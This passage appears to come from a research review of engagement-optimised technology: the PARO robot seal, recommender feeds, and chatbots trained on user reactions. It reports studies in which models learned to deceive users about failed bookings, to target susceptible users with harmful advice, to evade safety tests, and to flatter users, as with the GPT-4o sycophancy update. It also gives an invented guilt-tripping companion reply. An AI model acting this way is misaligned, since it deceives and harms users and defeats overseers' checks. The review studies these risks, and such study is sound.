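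More recently, in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026) placed working seals in the common rooms of six Japanese group homes for an hour, either once or three times a week, for a month. Among the 85 residents analysed, the more frequent sessions reduced the burden that care workers reported, but did not significantly reduce the severity of residents' symptoms. The trial had no switched-off seal for comparison. Staff were also told to step in if anyone monopolised PARO, which suppressed one of the behaviours that might have indicated dependence.

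PARO has the features that might cause dependence only in mild form. It cannot follow a resident home or resist an assistant who puts it away, and its only obvious way to prolong contact is to cry when ignored. Its learning could encourage use, since stroking serves as the reward, and Inoue and colleagues write that it gradually becomes more affectionate towards its user. A seal that one person kept for a year might therefore become harder to put down, but short sessions with shared seals are unlikely to reveal this.

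In a better test, people would keep either a working or a disabled seal for several months. Researchers could count how often each person reached for the seal, then take it away and measure the person's distress. If both groups missed their seals equally, the bond would probably come more from the soft body or the owner's imagination than from the electronics.

### Does the seal deceive people?

Some people object to robots like PARO because they may deceive the people they comfort. PARO's cry implies a need, and its happy response to stroking implies that someone has met that need, but PARO has no needs. A person with dementia may be unable to correct the false impression, and a relative may have consented to the sessions on their behalf. On this view, the comfort comes from exploiting impaired judgment, which would make it manipulation even if the designers and carers mean well.

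The usual reply is that comfort does not require a false belief. Adults hug soft toys they know to be lifeless, and Logan attributes children's connection with Huggable partly to their ability to suspend disbelief. A resident may likewise enjoy the seal while knowing it is lifeless, or may not care what it is. Carers sometimes treat agitation with antipsychotic drugs instead, and Moyle and colleagues list strokes, falls and death among the risks. Someone facing those risks might reasonably prefer a harmless illusion to the drugs.

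This reply is strongest when staff are candid, but the trial's script was not especially candid. Assistants introduced PARO as "a companion animal" that could move and respond to touch and speech. They used the same phrase for the disabled seal but added that it could not move. The script did not call either one a robot or a toy. Residents gave verbal assent before each session, but agreeing to hold a companion animal does not show that they understood what it was.

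The switched-off seal's results also weaken the argument that the benefits justify the illusion. Although it never cried or feigned pleasure, it did about as well as the working seal on mood and agitation after ten weeks, so for those purposes carers could usually offer the less deceptive version first. The working seal is easier to justify when a resident ignores the switched-off one, because the most reliable effect of its electronics was to hold attention. The trial's outcome measures did not include whether residents thought either seal was alive, so they cannot show how many residents the seals deceived or whether those were the residents they comforted.

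## Recommender feeds with personalisation removed

Switching off the robot seal PARO removed several features at once. A recommender feed, the stream of posts or videos shown to users of TikTok or Facebook, has some of those features without the others. It adapts to what people do and shows different people different items, but it has no face or voice of its own and never claims to have missed anyone. If people find a feed hard to stop using, the reason can't be that the software claims to be a person.

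The separation is not perfect. A feed draws on a record of what the user has watched, which is a limited form of memory. Apps that play the next video unasked or send notifications also have some initiative. The posts are full of people with faces, voices and feelings, so a feed has a lot of social content even without a social agent.

### Ranking by predicted behaviour

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, describe how Twitter, now X, ranked posts in April 2023. For each tweet, the software predicted whether the user would engage with it in any of ten ways, including retweeting it, replying to it, watching its video or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A ranking system of this kind multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

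score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(watch) + …

The company sets the weights, and a model estimates the probabilities from past behaviour. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply, whether angry or friendly, has a weight of 10. A photo of a friend's baby has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A post insulting the user's football club has a 2 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.4 = 0.42 and appears first.

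The feed is personalised because the probabilities differ between users. The invented figures below show how many minutes two users would spend on each of two videos.

| Invented data | Video X | Video Y |
|---|---|---|
| **User A** | 8 | 2 |
| **User B** | 2 | 6 |
| **Average** | 5 | 4 |

If the app has to show both users the same video, its best choice is X, and they watch for 5 minutes on average. If it shows X to A and Y to B, the average is 7. The two extra minutes come entirely from matching videos to users, since the available videos are the same. The increase doesn't measure whether either user wanted to spend the time. A might have spent her 8 minutes on a carpentry lesson she had been meaning to find or on a quarrel she regretted opening.

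Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, made a similar comparison for Netflix, using the viewing histories of two million users. They estimate that recommending the most popular titles to everyone would cut engagement by 12 per cent, and recommending titles at random would cut it by 16 per cent, so most of what the system adds over random choice comes from personalisation. These figures come from a model, which the team checked against a randomised experiment on the mix of recommendations. Most of the team worked for Netflix. They decline to estimate what the recommendations are worth to viewers.

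Personalisation can also serve an end that few people would object to. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* reports a randomised trial with 7,750 pupils on Freadom, an app that helps Indian children learn English. Personalising one section of the app raised engagement by 60 per cent in that section and by 14 per cent across the app. A child who reads more stories because they suit her has not obviously lost anything, so a rise in engagement alone is not evidence of manipulation.

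### What happened when platforms dropped the ranking

The largest removal experiment ran on Facebook and Instagram between October and December 2020. Andrew Guess and 16 other academics worked with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, to study 23,000 consenting users on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Some got a chronological feed, while a control group kept the usual ranking. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports that the chronological feed "substantially decreased the time they spent on the platforms". It also increased the political and untrustworthy content users saw on both platforms and decreased uncivil content on Facebook. Users' political attitudes, knowledge and polarisation did not change significantly over the three months.

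Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote. A more serious limit is that a chronological feed is still personal, because each user has chosen whom to follow. The experiment removed the platform's predictions but not these choices, many of which the ranking may have influenced.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 active American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment tested switching the algorithm on as well as switching it off.

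Switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. It also moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, the share of Republican priorities among the issues that users ranked as important rose by 4.7 percentage points. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on engagement or opinions. A small sample can't explain this, because that part of the experiment had three times as many participants. Neither change affected party allegiance, hostility between the parties or well-being.

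Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, and a chronological feed also shows posts from followed accounts. People who had used the algorithm for years could therefore still see much of what it had led them to after it was removed. However, the two groups had chosen their original feeds, so they may have differed in ways the team could not measure.

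It is doubtful that personalisation caused the change of opinion. The algorithm gave conservative posts a larger share of political space than the chronological feed did, both for Democrats and for everyone else. An identical feed for every reader, with a similar conservative tilt, might have had a similar effect. The experiment is good evidence that a ranking system can persuade people without talking to them, but it can't separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of the tilt.

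*For you vs. for everyone* (2025) is the nearest thing to a removal experiment for TikTok. Its 88 participants used their normal feed for a week, then a less personalised one for a week. With the less personalised feed, they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and reported more control over their use, but enjoyed it less. The loss of enjoyment suggests that personalisation had given these users something they valued as well as something they struggled to resist. All participants used the feeds in the same order, and there was no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from keeping a daily record of their habits.

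Data from TikTok users provide weaker evidence about longer-term use. UW News (2024) describes a University of Washington study of 347 people who shared their viewing data. Their average daily time on the app rose from about 29 minutes on the first day to 50 minutes on the 120th. Personalisation may not explain the whole increase, because users were also learning how to use the app as it adapted to their tastes. The sample was also unlikely to include people who had tried TikTok and given it up.

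All these experiments changed the feeds of some users and left the rest of the platform unchanged. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if everyone had a chronological feed. Estimated engagement fell by 1.5 retweets per user on average, though it rose in about a third of the months. The model also estimated that the debate would become less segregated, an effect that is visible only across the whole network and that an experiment on individual users would miss.

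### The sleep reminders that kept people awake

A field experiment on a large short-video platform shows how an adaptive feed can work against its operators' aims. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 in the morning, the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to get some rest. Users were assigned to the campaign at random.

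Late-night use among those users rose by 14.75 per cent, and their overall use by 2.18 per cent. Some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. In Luo and colleagues' explanation, the recommender had previously shown some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they liked them. When the reminders led people to watch, the recommender gained that data and gave related videos more weight after the campaign ended.

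The platform's logs support this account because they show that users' feeds changed after the campaign. But the experiment didn't test it directly, because no group got the reminders from a recommender that had stopped learning. Some users might instead have become interested in celebrities and looked for more. Even so, the platform wanted people to go to bed and its software turned the message into a reason to stay up, which is the kind of unintended influence that Fogg's definition of persuasion may leave out.

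### Engagement and what users say they want

Milli and colleagues measured how much engagement differs from what people say they value. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated the tweets in random order without being told which list each came from. For each tweet, they answered questions including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

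Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter had already found in internal experiments that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. The extra time therefore seems to have come with little extra satisfaction, which resembles wanting without liking. The comparison is loose, though, because the time and the ratings come from different groups of users.

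Ranking a feed by what users say they want has its own problems. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets each user rated highest out of about 20. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People's considered choices can also be partisan, and people may tell a survey that they want worthier reading than they really do. The simulation also used a small pool of tweets, half of which the platform's algorithm had picked.

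Some researchers have changed the ranking itself to see what a platform would lose. One team wrote a browser extension that used a language model to move hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds, and Scientific American reports that this changed how polarised they were. The Decoder adds that people whose feeds ranked these posts lower spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people in 2024 and reports lower polarisation without a loss of engagement. If these results hold up, a company could make its feed less hostile and lose little engagement.

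Users have a harder time changing a feed by themselves. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, audited TikTok, which draws inferences from signals such as how long a person watches a video. According to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs*, users' feedback changed the feed, but the effect wore off unless they kept repeating it. The effect of a single late night of watching presumably wears off too, but people add watch time without trying and have to remember to object.

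*A seat at the table* (Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) covers teenagers' experiences and perceptions of recommendation algorithms. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the worry that additional engagement may not be "time well spent". Such accounts can document the worry, but only experiments like those above can show how much of the time people spend results from the ranking.

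### Habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) looked for dependence rather than heavy use in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using something today increases the demand for it tomorrow, and a self-control problem means using more today than one would have chosen in advance.

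To measure habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Cutting down made it easier for the group to keep their use low after the payments stopped. They used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

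A test of self-control let another randomly selected group of participants set daily limits on each app, which in most cases they could not immediately override. Using the limits was optional and unpaid. Use still fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and 78 per cent of the group set limits that restricted them and kept them to the end. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they were content with their habits.

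The study's best-known estimate, that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, comes from a model as well as the experiment. In the model, the limits remove self-control problems completely, so the direct effect of those problems is the 22 minutes. Those minutes also build habit, which makes further use more appealing until it fades, and that further use builds more habit. Once this process settles, the total is 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use. More than half of the estimate therefore depends on the model's assumptions about habit, including that it fades at a constant rate.

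People seemed to understand their habits but not to act on that understanding. They predicted quite accurately how long the effect of the payments would last. But when they learned three weeks ahead that the payments were coming, they hardly cut back beforehand, although someone who fully accounted for habit would have started early.

In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress how much people varied. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The payments improved self-reported well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration. They also note that people can overuse a product and still get a good deal of value from it. Participants volunteered in response to advertisements, and the experiment began early in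 the coronavirus pandemic, before short videos had spread across the major platforms.

The main limitation for comparing design features is that the experiment varied payments and limits while everyone kept the same apps. The total also included use of a web browser, which has no feed. The 31 per cent is therefore an estimate of how much use people would prefer to avoid, and these data cannot show how much of it would disappear if the feeds stopped personalising. TikTok participants' reports of more control with a less personalised feed hint that some of it would.

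### Serving preferences and shifting them

The discussion so far has assumed that the user's tastes are fixed and the recommender only has to find them. But a recommender that maximises engagement over many sessions can also change those tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy, a possibility Carroll and colleagues consider in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022).

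A hypothetical user watches carpentry videos for 5 minutes at a time and political quarrels for 3. His carpentry viewing stays at 5 minutes, but each quarrel he watches makes him watch the next one for a minute longer. A recommender that looks one session ahead picks carpentry every time and gets 50 minutes over ten sessions. One that plans for all ten picks quarrels and gets 3 + 4 + … + 12 = 75 minutes. Judged by his original tastes, those ten quarrels are worth only 30 minutes to him, compared with 50 for the carpentry. The longer planning horizon is enough to cause this, even if no one wants him to become angrier.

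Carroll and colleagues ran simulations of this kind to compare an ordinary recommender with one penalised for shifting users' preferences.

| Standard for judging the recommendations | Ordinary recommender | Recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' starting tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes users would have developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

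The ordinary recommender did better only when judged by the tastes it had helped to produce. By the other two standards, its recommendations had negative value. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent but led to recommendations that did well by all three standards. The choice of standard is partly a question of values. Someone who comes to love jazz because an app kept playing it has also had his tastes shifted, and he would not want a designer to have prevented that to protect his original tastes.

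These users were simulated, and their tastes changed because the researchers had written rules to change them. It is much less certain how much this happens to real people. Gauthier and colleagues come closest to observing it. After a few weeks with the algorithm, real users of X changed their opinions and the accounts they followed, which is a lasting change in what they choose to see. But nobody in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, so the team could not track an individual's new tastes after the algorithm was removed. There is also no sign in the data that the algorithm promoted activists because their followers would be more engaged later.

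The habits that Allcott and colleagues measured are also a preference shift, because using the apps made people want to use them more. The shift was in quantity, and the ranking may not have caused it. People watched more celebrities after the sleep reminders, which could be a third example, but Luo and colleagues interpret this as people discovering a taste they already had. To tell discovery from change, researchers would have to measure what people like before a recommender influences them, and platforms rarely have such a measurement for anyone who already has an account.

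The field evidence supports a modest version of the theory, in which feeds can have lasting effects on what people follow, think and do. It does not yet show a deployed recommender steering people towards tastes that are more profitable to serve.

### From a feed to a single conversational partner

People can become dependent on a product without a social agent, and this is the finding that applies most safely to chatbots. Many of Allcott's participants wanted to use their phones less and paid for help doing so, though no app had claimed to be lonely. If a study found that people struggle to stop using a talking companion, its claims of personhood could be one cause, but a fair share of the difficulty might occur with any product that is always at hand and always has something new.

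The figures for personalisation are harder to transfer to chatbots. A feed picks from existing items, most of which will bore any given user, so knowing who the user is helps a lot. A chatbot writes its answer to fit the question, so someone who asks about a sick dog gets an answer about a sick dog, whether or not the system has a profile of them. An ordinary chatbot therefore already does much of the matching that a feed achieves through personalisation, and adding a profile may make less difference. Akbulut and colleagues found something similar with advice from chatbots over five days, when most of the changes in how people regarded the AI came from repeated use, with or without personalisation.

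In other respects a chatbot could have more influence than a feed. The recommender in the quarrel example can only exploit an appetite for quarrels if people have filmed enough of them, whereas a language model can generate new ones on demand. Developers can also train the model on users' reactions, which lets predicted engagement shape the wording of its replies. Someone scrolling a feed can see that a post comes from a stranger with an agenda, but a chatbot both selects the content and delivers it, so the user may not notice that anything has been selected.

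Time spent is also hard to compare between feeds and chatbots, because videos keep playing after a person stops paying attention, while a conversation stalls unless the user types or speaks. An hour with a chatbot probably reflects more deliberate choice than an hour with a feed, though it could equally reflect a stronger urge to keep using it.

An experimenter could give half of a chatbot's users a system tuned to their own past reactions, and the other half a system tuned just as thoroughly to a stranger's. This would apply the swap from the two-video example, in which A and B would each watch for only 2 minutes if the app mixed up their profiles. Both groups would get equally polished replies from an equally warm character, so any difference in how long they stayed, or in how hard they found it to stop, would have to come from the match between system and user. The experimenter could also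 ask users a week later whether the time had been worth it, which engagement does not measure.

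## Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

When a company trains a chatbot on its users' reactions, the training changes the chatbot's replies, including how warm they are, how readily it agrees and what it says when someone wants to leave. Like the talking bear trained on other children's responses, the chatbot doesn't need a memory or profile of a new user for this kind of adaptation.

### How a reaction becomes a reply

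The process starts with a log of conversations. Most people never say whether they liked a particular reply, so the company's software labels each one automatically, for example with a 1 if the user wrote back and a 0 if the conversation ended there. The label could also record a thumbs-up or a return visit the next day. A second model, called a reward model, then learns from many such examples to predict the label:

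R(reply) = P(label = 1 | reply, conversation so far)

The company can use these scores in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot drafts several replies and the software sends the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the company adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Selection can only pick from replies the chatbot already produces, whereas repeated training can make a rare kind of reply common. In both cases the new conversations go into the log, and the company can repeat the process.

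Software that chooses the highest-scoring reply can choose a harmful one. Suppose a woman tells her companion app at one in the morning that she has a meeting at nine and ought to sleep. The chatbot drafts four replies, and the reward model scores each one by estimating how likely she is to answer it.

| Draft reply (invented data) | Chance that she writes back |
|---|---|
| Wishes her good night | 15% |
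| Wishes her good night and good luck with the meeting | 30% |
| Asks whether her sister ever called | 65% |
| Complains that she always leaves when it needs her | 80% |

The software sends the complaint because the label records only whether people answered, and people answer accusations as well as good questions. If the label had recorded whether users returned the next day, the complaint might have scored worst, because it could discourage the user from opening the app again.

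### XiaoIce and Chai

Microsoft launched the chatbot XiaoIce in China in 2014, with the persona of an affectionate 18-year-old girl. Zhou, Li and colleagues explain in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (2018) that they optimised it for conversation turns per session. The average rose from 5 turns in the first version to 23 in the fourth, released in 2016, and was still 23 in 2018. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in the team's own study.

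The increase can't be credited solely to training on engagement. New versions brought new abilities, such as handling images and voice calls, and the number of users grew from 2.9 million to 660 million. Engineers did much of the selection by trial and error. The comparison with human conversation is also a poor measure of quality, since two friends can arrange dinner in four turns.

The team knew that a chatbot could inflate this measure, for instance by repeatedly asking "what do you mean?" to prolong a chat. They therefore averaged the measure over one to six months, reasoning that few people would return to a dull chatbot. A chatbot could still raise the average with tricks that users enjoy but that are bad for them. The longest text conversation lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and ran to 7,151 turns. To protect users' health, the team set a 30-minute timeout on sessions, which limited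 what they were trying to increase. They also warned that XiaoIce's "perfect" personality could give people unrealistic expectations and lead to addiction.

In one conversation that Zhou and colleagues present as a success, a woman exhausted from waiting for a late train says good night, and XiaoIce replies that it isn't sleepy yet. They exchange more than 30 further messages, which the team credits with restoring her confidence after a break-up. The number of turns would be the same whether the conversation comforted her or made her lose a night's sleep.

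*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) reports a cleaner test by Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The company gave separate groups of new users the same underlying chatbot. One group's chatbot had no reward model. For each of the other three groups, a reward model trained on different labels picked the highest-scoring of four candidate replies. The table shows the changes relative to the group without a reward model.

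| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Since the underlying chatbot was the same, the differences came from which drafts the software sent. Selecting for continued conversation produced the longest chats but the smallest gain in return visits. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) also reports that, among users of an earlier chatbot, Zo, those with the longest sessions had fewer of them, though this is only a correlation. A company that maximises one measure of engagement may therefore lose some of another.

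The percentages are relative, so if 10 in 100 users would have been active on day 30 without a reward model, the best one would raise that to 13. Engagement also depends on more than the content of the replies, since adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent. Still, the gains in conversation length grew steadily with the amount of training data, reaching about 50 per cent with 24 million examples, and had not levelled off.

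This is strong evidence that selecting replies by users' reactions makes people talk for longer and come back more often, but Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether it makes them dependent.

### Training on simulated users

Chatbots trained on their users' reactions might hold longer conversations simply because they tell better jokes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation to find out what else this kind of training can favour. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

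Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book travel with a tool that always failed, and the simulated users, who couldn't see the failure, gave poor ratings when told about it. The model began saying the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In a therapy-like setting, it encouraged people who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, and when they raised politics, it agreed with even extreme opinions.

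In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The team then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded sound advice and a few rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when those few were only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to give them that encouragement while treating the others properly.

A model can earn more reward by singling out the users who prefer harmful advice. Suppose 98 of 100 users give sound advice +1 and harmful advice −1, and the other two do the reverse. If everyone gets sound advice, the total is 98 − 2 = 96. If the model can recognise the two exceptions and give them harmful advice, the total rises to 100, and all four extra points come from harming those two people. The same kind of matching raised viewing time in the two-video example. In the experiment, the model recognised susceptible users from background descriptions implying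 that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the team removed the explicit hints about gullibility.

The usual safeguards worked poorly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained on a group of users of whom 2 per cent were susceptible. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot steered people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

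No real people took part. The team designed the feedback to be exploitable and chose the 2 per cent figure themselves, so it is not an estimate of how many people are susceptible. The study shows that if such people exist and a model can recognise them, ordinary training can lead it to target them. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. Training over conversations of up to ten steps did not make the harm markedly worse. However, that training was unstable, so it is a weak test of the theory that planning further ahead encourages manipulation.

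Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, which used human evaluators and found that models trained on human feedback could learn to convince people of wrong answers. A failed ChatGPT update and experiments on advice have since provided evidence on other parts of the argument.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began a full return to the previous version the next day.

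OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a signal can change which reply wins even if the other signals stay the same. Suppose a frank reply scores 8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 6. If users rate the frank reply 2 and the flattering one 9, and the company adds these ratings at half weight, the totals become 9 and 10.5, so the flattering reply wins.

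The model did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users liked it. Neither the training nor the trial was well suited to catching sycophancy. The trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, all of which flattery can improve.

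Days after the launch, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. XiaoIce's developers had also relied on a longer time horizon. Considering satisfaction over a longer period would help if people eventually tire of flattery, but not if they remain satisfied with bad advice.

The episode supports Williams and colleagues' claim that users' ratings can push a chatbot towards pleasing people at their expense. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account doesn't compare the update with an otherwise identical version without the new signal. The company said each change had looked beneficial individually, so the cause may have been an interaction between the changes. It also described a general shift in behaviour and gave no indication that the model singled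 out vulnerable users.

### What OpenAI has measured since

OpenAI had evidence about heavy use before the failed update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in the company's research with MIT, the heaviest users had the worst average mental and social outcomes. The research included the four-week trial and a survey of more than 4,000 users. People who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Some employees also considered the study too small and poorly designed. The safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but the company didn't do this until months later.

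OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says GPT-5, released in August 2025, made meaningful progress in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. The company updated the model on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users and 0.03 per cent of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

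OpenAI also estimated that the October update had reduced replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80 per cent in everyday use. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, 97 per cent of the new model's replies passed an automated test, compared with 50 per cent for the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians who reviewed replies to such conversations found 42 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time across the sensitive topics they rated.

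Testing difficult conversations makes sense because a problem that affects so few users would barely show up in an average over all of them. But the tests score only the model's replies, so a reply that encourages someone to call a friend counts as a success even if the person ignores it and keeps chatting until 3 a.m. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in MIT's own tests, GPT-5 was much better at handling simulated mental health crises but still weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

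OpenAI has kept this approach for later models. It says the main measure in its GPT-5.6 safety benchmarks is whether a reply contains anything its policies disallow. In *GPT 5.5*, a post about the earlier model, the blogger thezvi saw no improvement on the mental health and emotional measures and noted that they also test for disallowed content. To learn whether users have become less dependent, OpenAI would have to follow them over time, for instance by asking them some months later whether they had tried to cut down and failed.

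### What agreeable advice does to people

Flattery would matter less if people discounted it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 language models requests for advice, and the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In a set of Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The Decoder describes one such post, by someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up commendable.

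The GPT-4o replies came from a version dated November 2024, months before the failed update, so the model's sycophancy can't have started with the new thumbs signal.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how the agreeable condition differed from the critical one in the first and third experiments.

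| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right (seven-point scale) | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the conflict (seven-point scale) | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in its competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |

The second experiment had similar results. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 per cent of those in the agreeable condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent in the critical one.

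The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine. The friendly tone had no significant effect on whether people felt in the right or wanted to repair the conflict. In the second experiment, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more, but its agreement with them swayed their judgment about as much as it did for those who knew it came from an AI. The influence therefore came mainly from the content of the advice. A friendly tone in a single message is much weaker than a companion's claim to love its user, so these results don't rule out that claims of personhood have an effect.

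Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the study that, in the live chats, they instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The results therefore show the difference between a chatbot that takes the user's side and one that blames the user, and the blame may account for some of that difference. The team didn't include a neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. It is also unclear who was at fault in the real conflicts, and someone who had been treated badly might have been right not to apologise.

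The title's claim about dependence goes further than the data. After one session, participants said they would use the AI again for similar questions, but this doesn't show that they would find it hard to stop. Still, ratings and return visits are the signals that matter to a company training on feedback. Cheng and colleagues showed that real people give better ratings to replies that make them surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. Williams and colleagues had to simulate this link. The pattern held across personality types and demographic groups, so far more than a small minority of people may reward this milder kind of bad advice.

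### Does manipulation need intent?

Fogg attributed a persuasive computer's intent to the people behind it, but in the booking simulation the model lied even though nobody told it to and no user wanted it to. If manipulation requires intent, either the lie wasn't manipulation or the model itself had the intent.

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by having a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning often included plans to manipulate or deceive users, and nearly always included claims that harmful advice was good for them. But such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it can't establish what, if anything, the model intended.

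The best reason to require intent is that it separates manipulation from accident. If a faulty tool wrongly reports success and a chatbot repeats this, the chatbot has misled the user but hardly manipulated them. However, training history also provides a way to make this distinction. The chatbot with the faulty tool would have made the same false claim regardless of how users had reacted in the past, whereas the trained model lies because earlier lies earned good ratings. People sometimes judge each other this way too. A man who learned as a child that crying gets him what he wants may cry in arguments without any plan, and his partner may still reasonably call it manipulative.

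Rewarding a chatbot for its effects on people does not by itself make it manipulative. A tutoring program trained on pupils' exam results is rewarded for changing what they believe, and it may do so by explaining fractions well. To be manipulative, a reply must also work by bypassing or exploiting the person's judgment. The booking lie does this, and so does encouraging drug use in someone who relies on the chatbot and is easily convinced.

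It is harder to say whether sycophantic advice is manipulative. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were free to reject the opinion they received. But the agreeable replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and participants called them objective or fair about as often as the critical ones. People who can't tell that an adviser always takes their side will have trouble discounting the advice, which brings it closer to manipulation.

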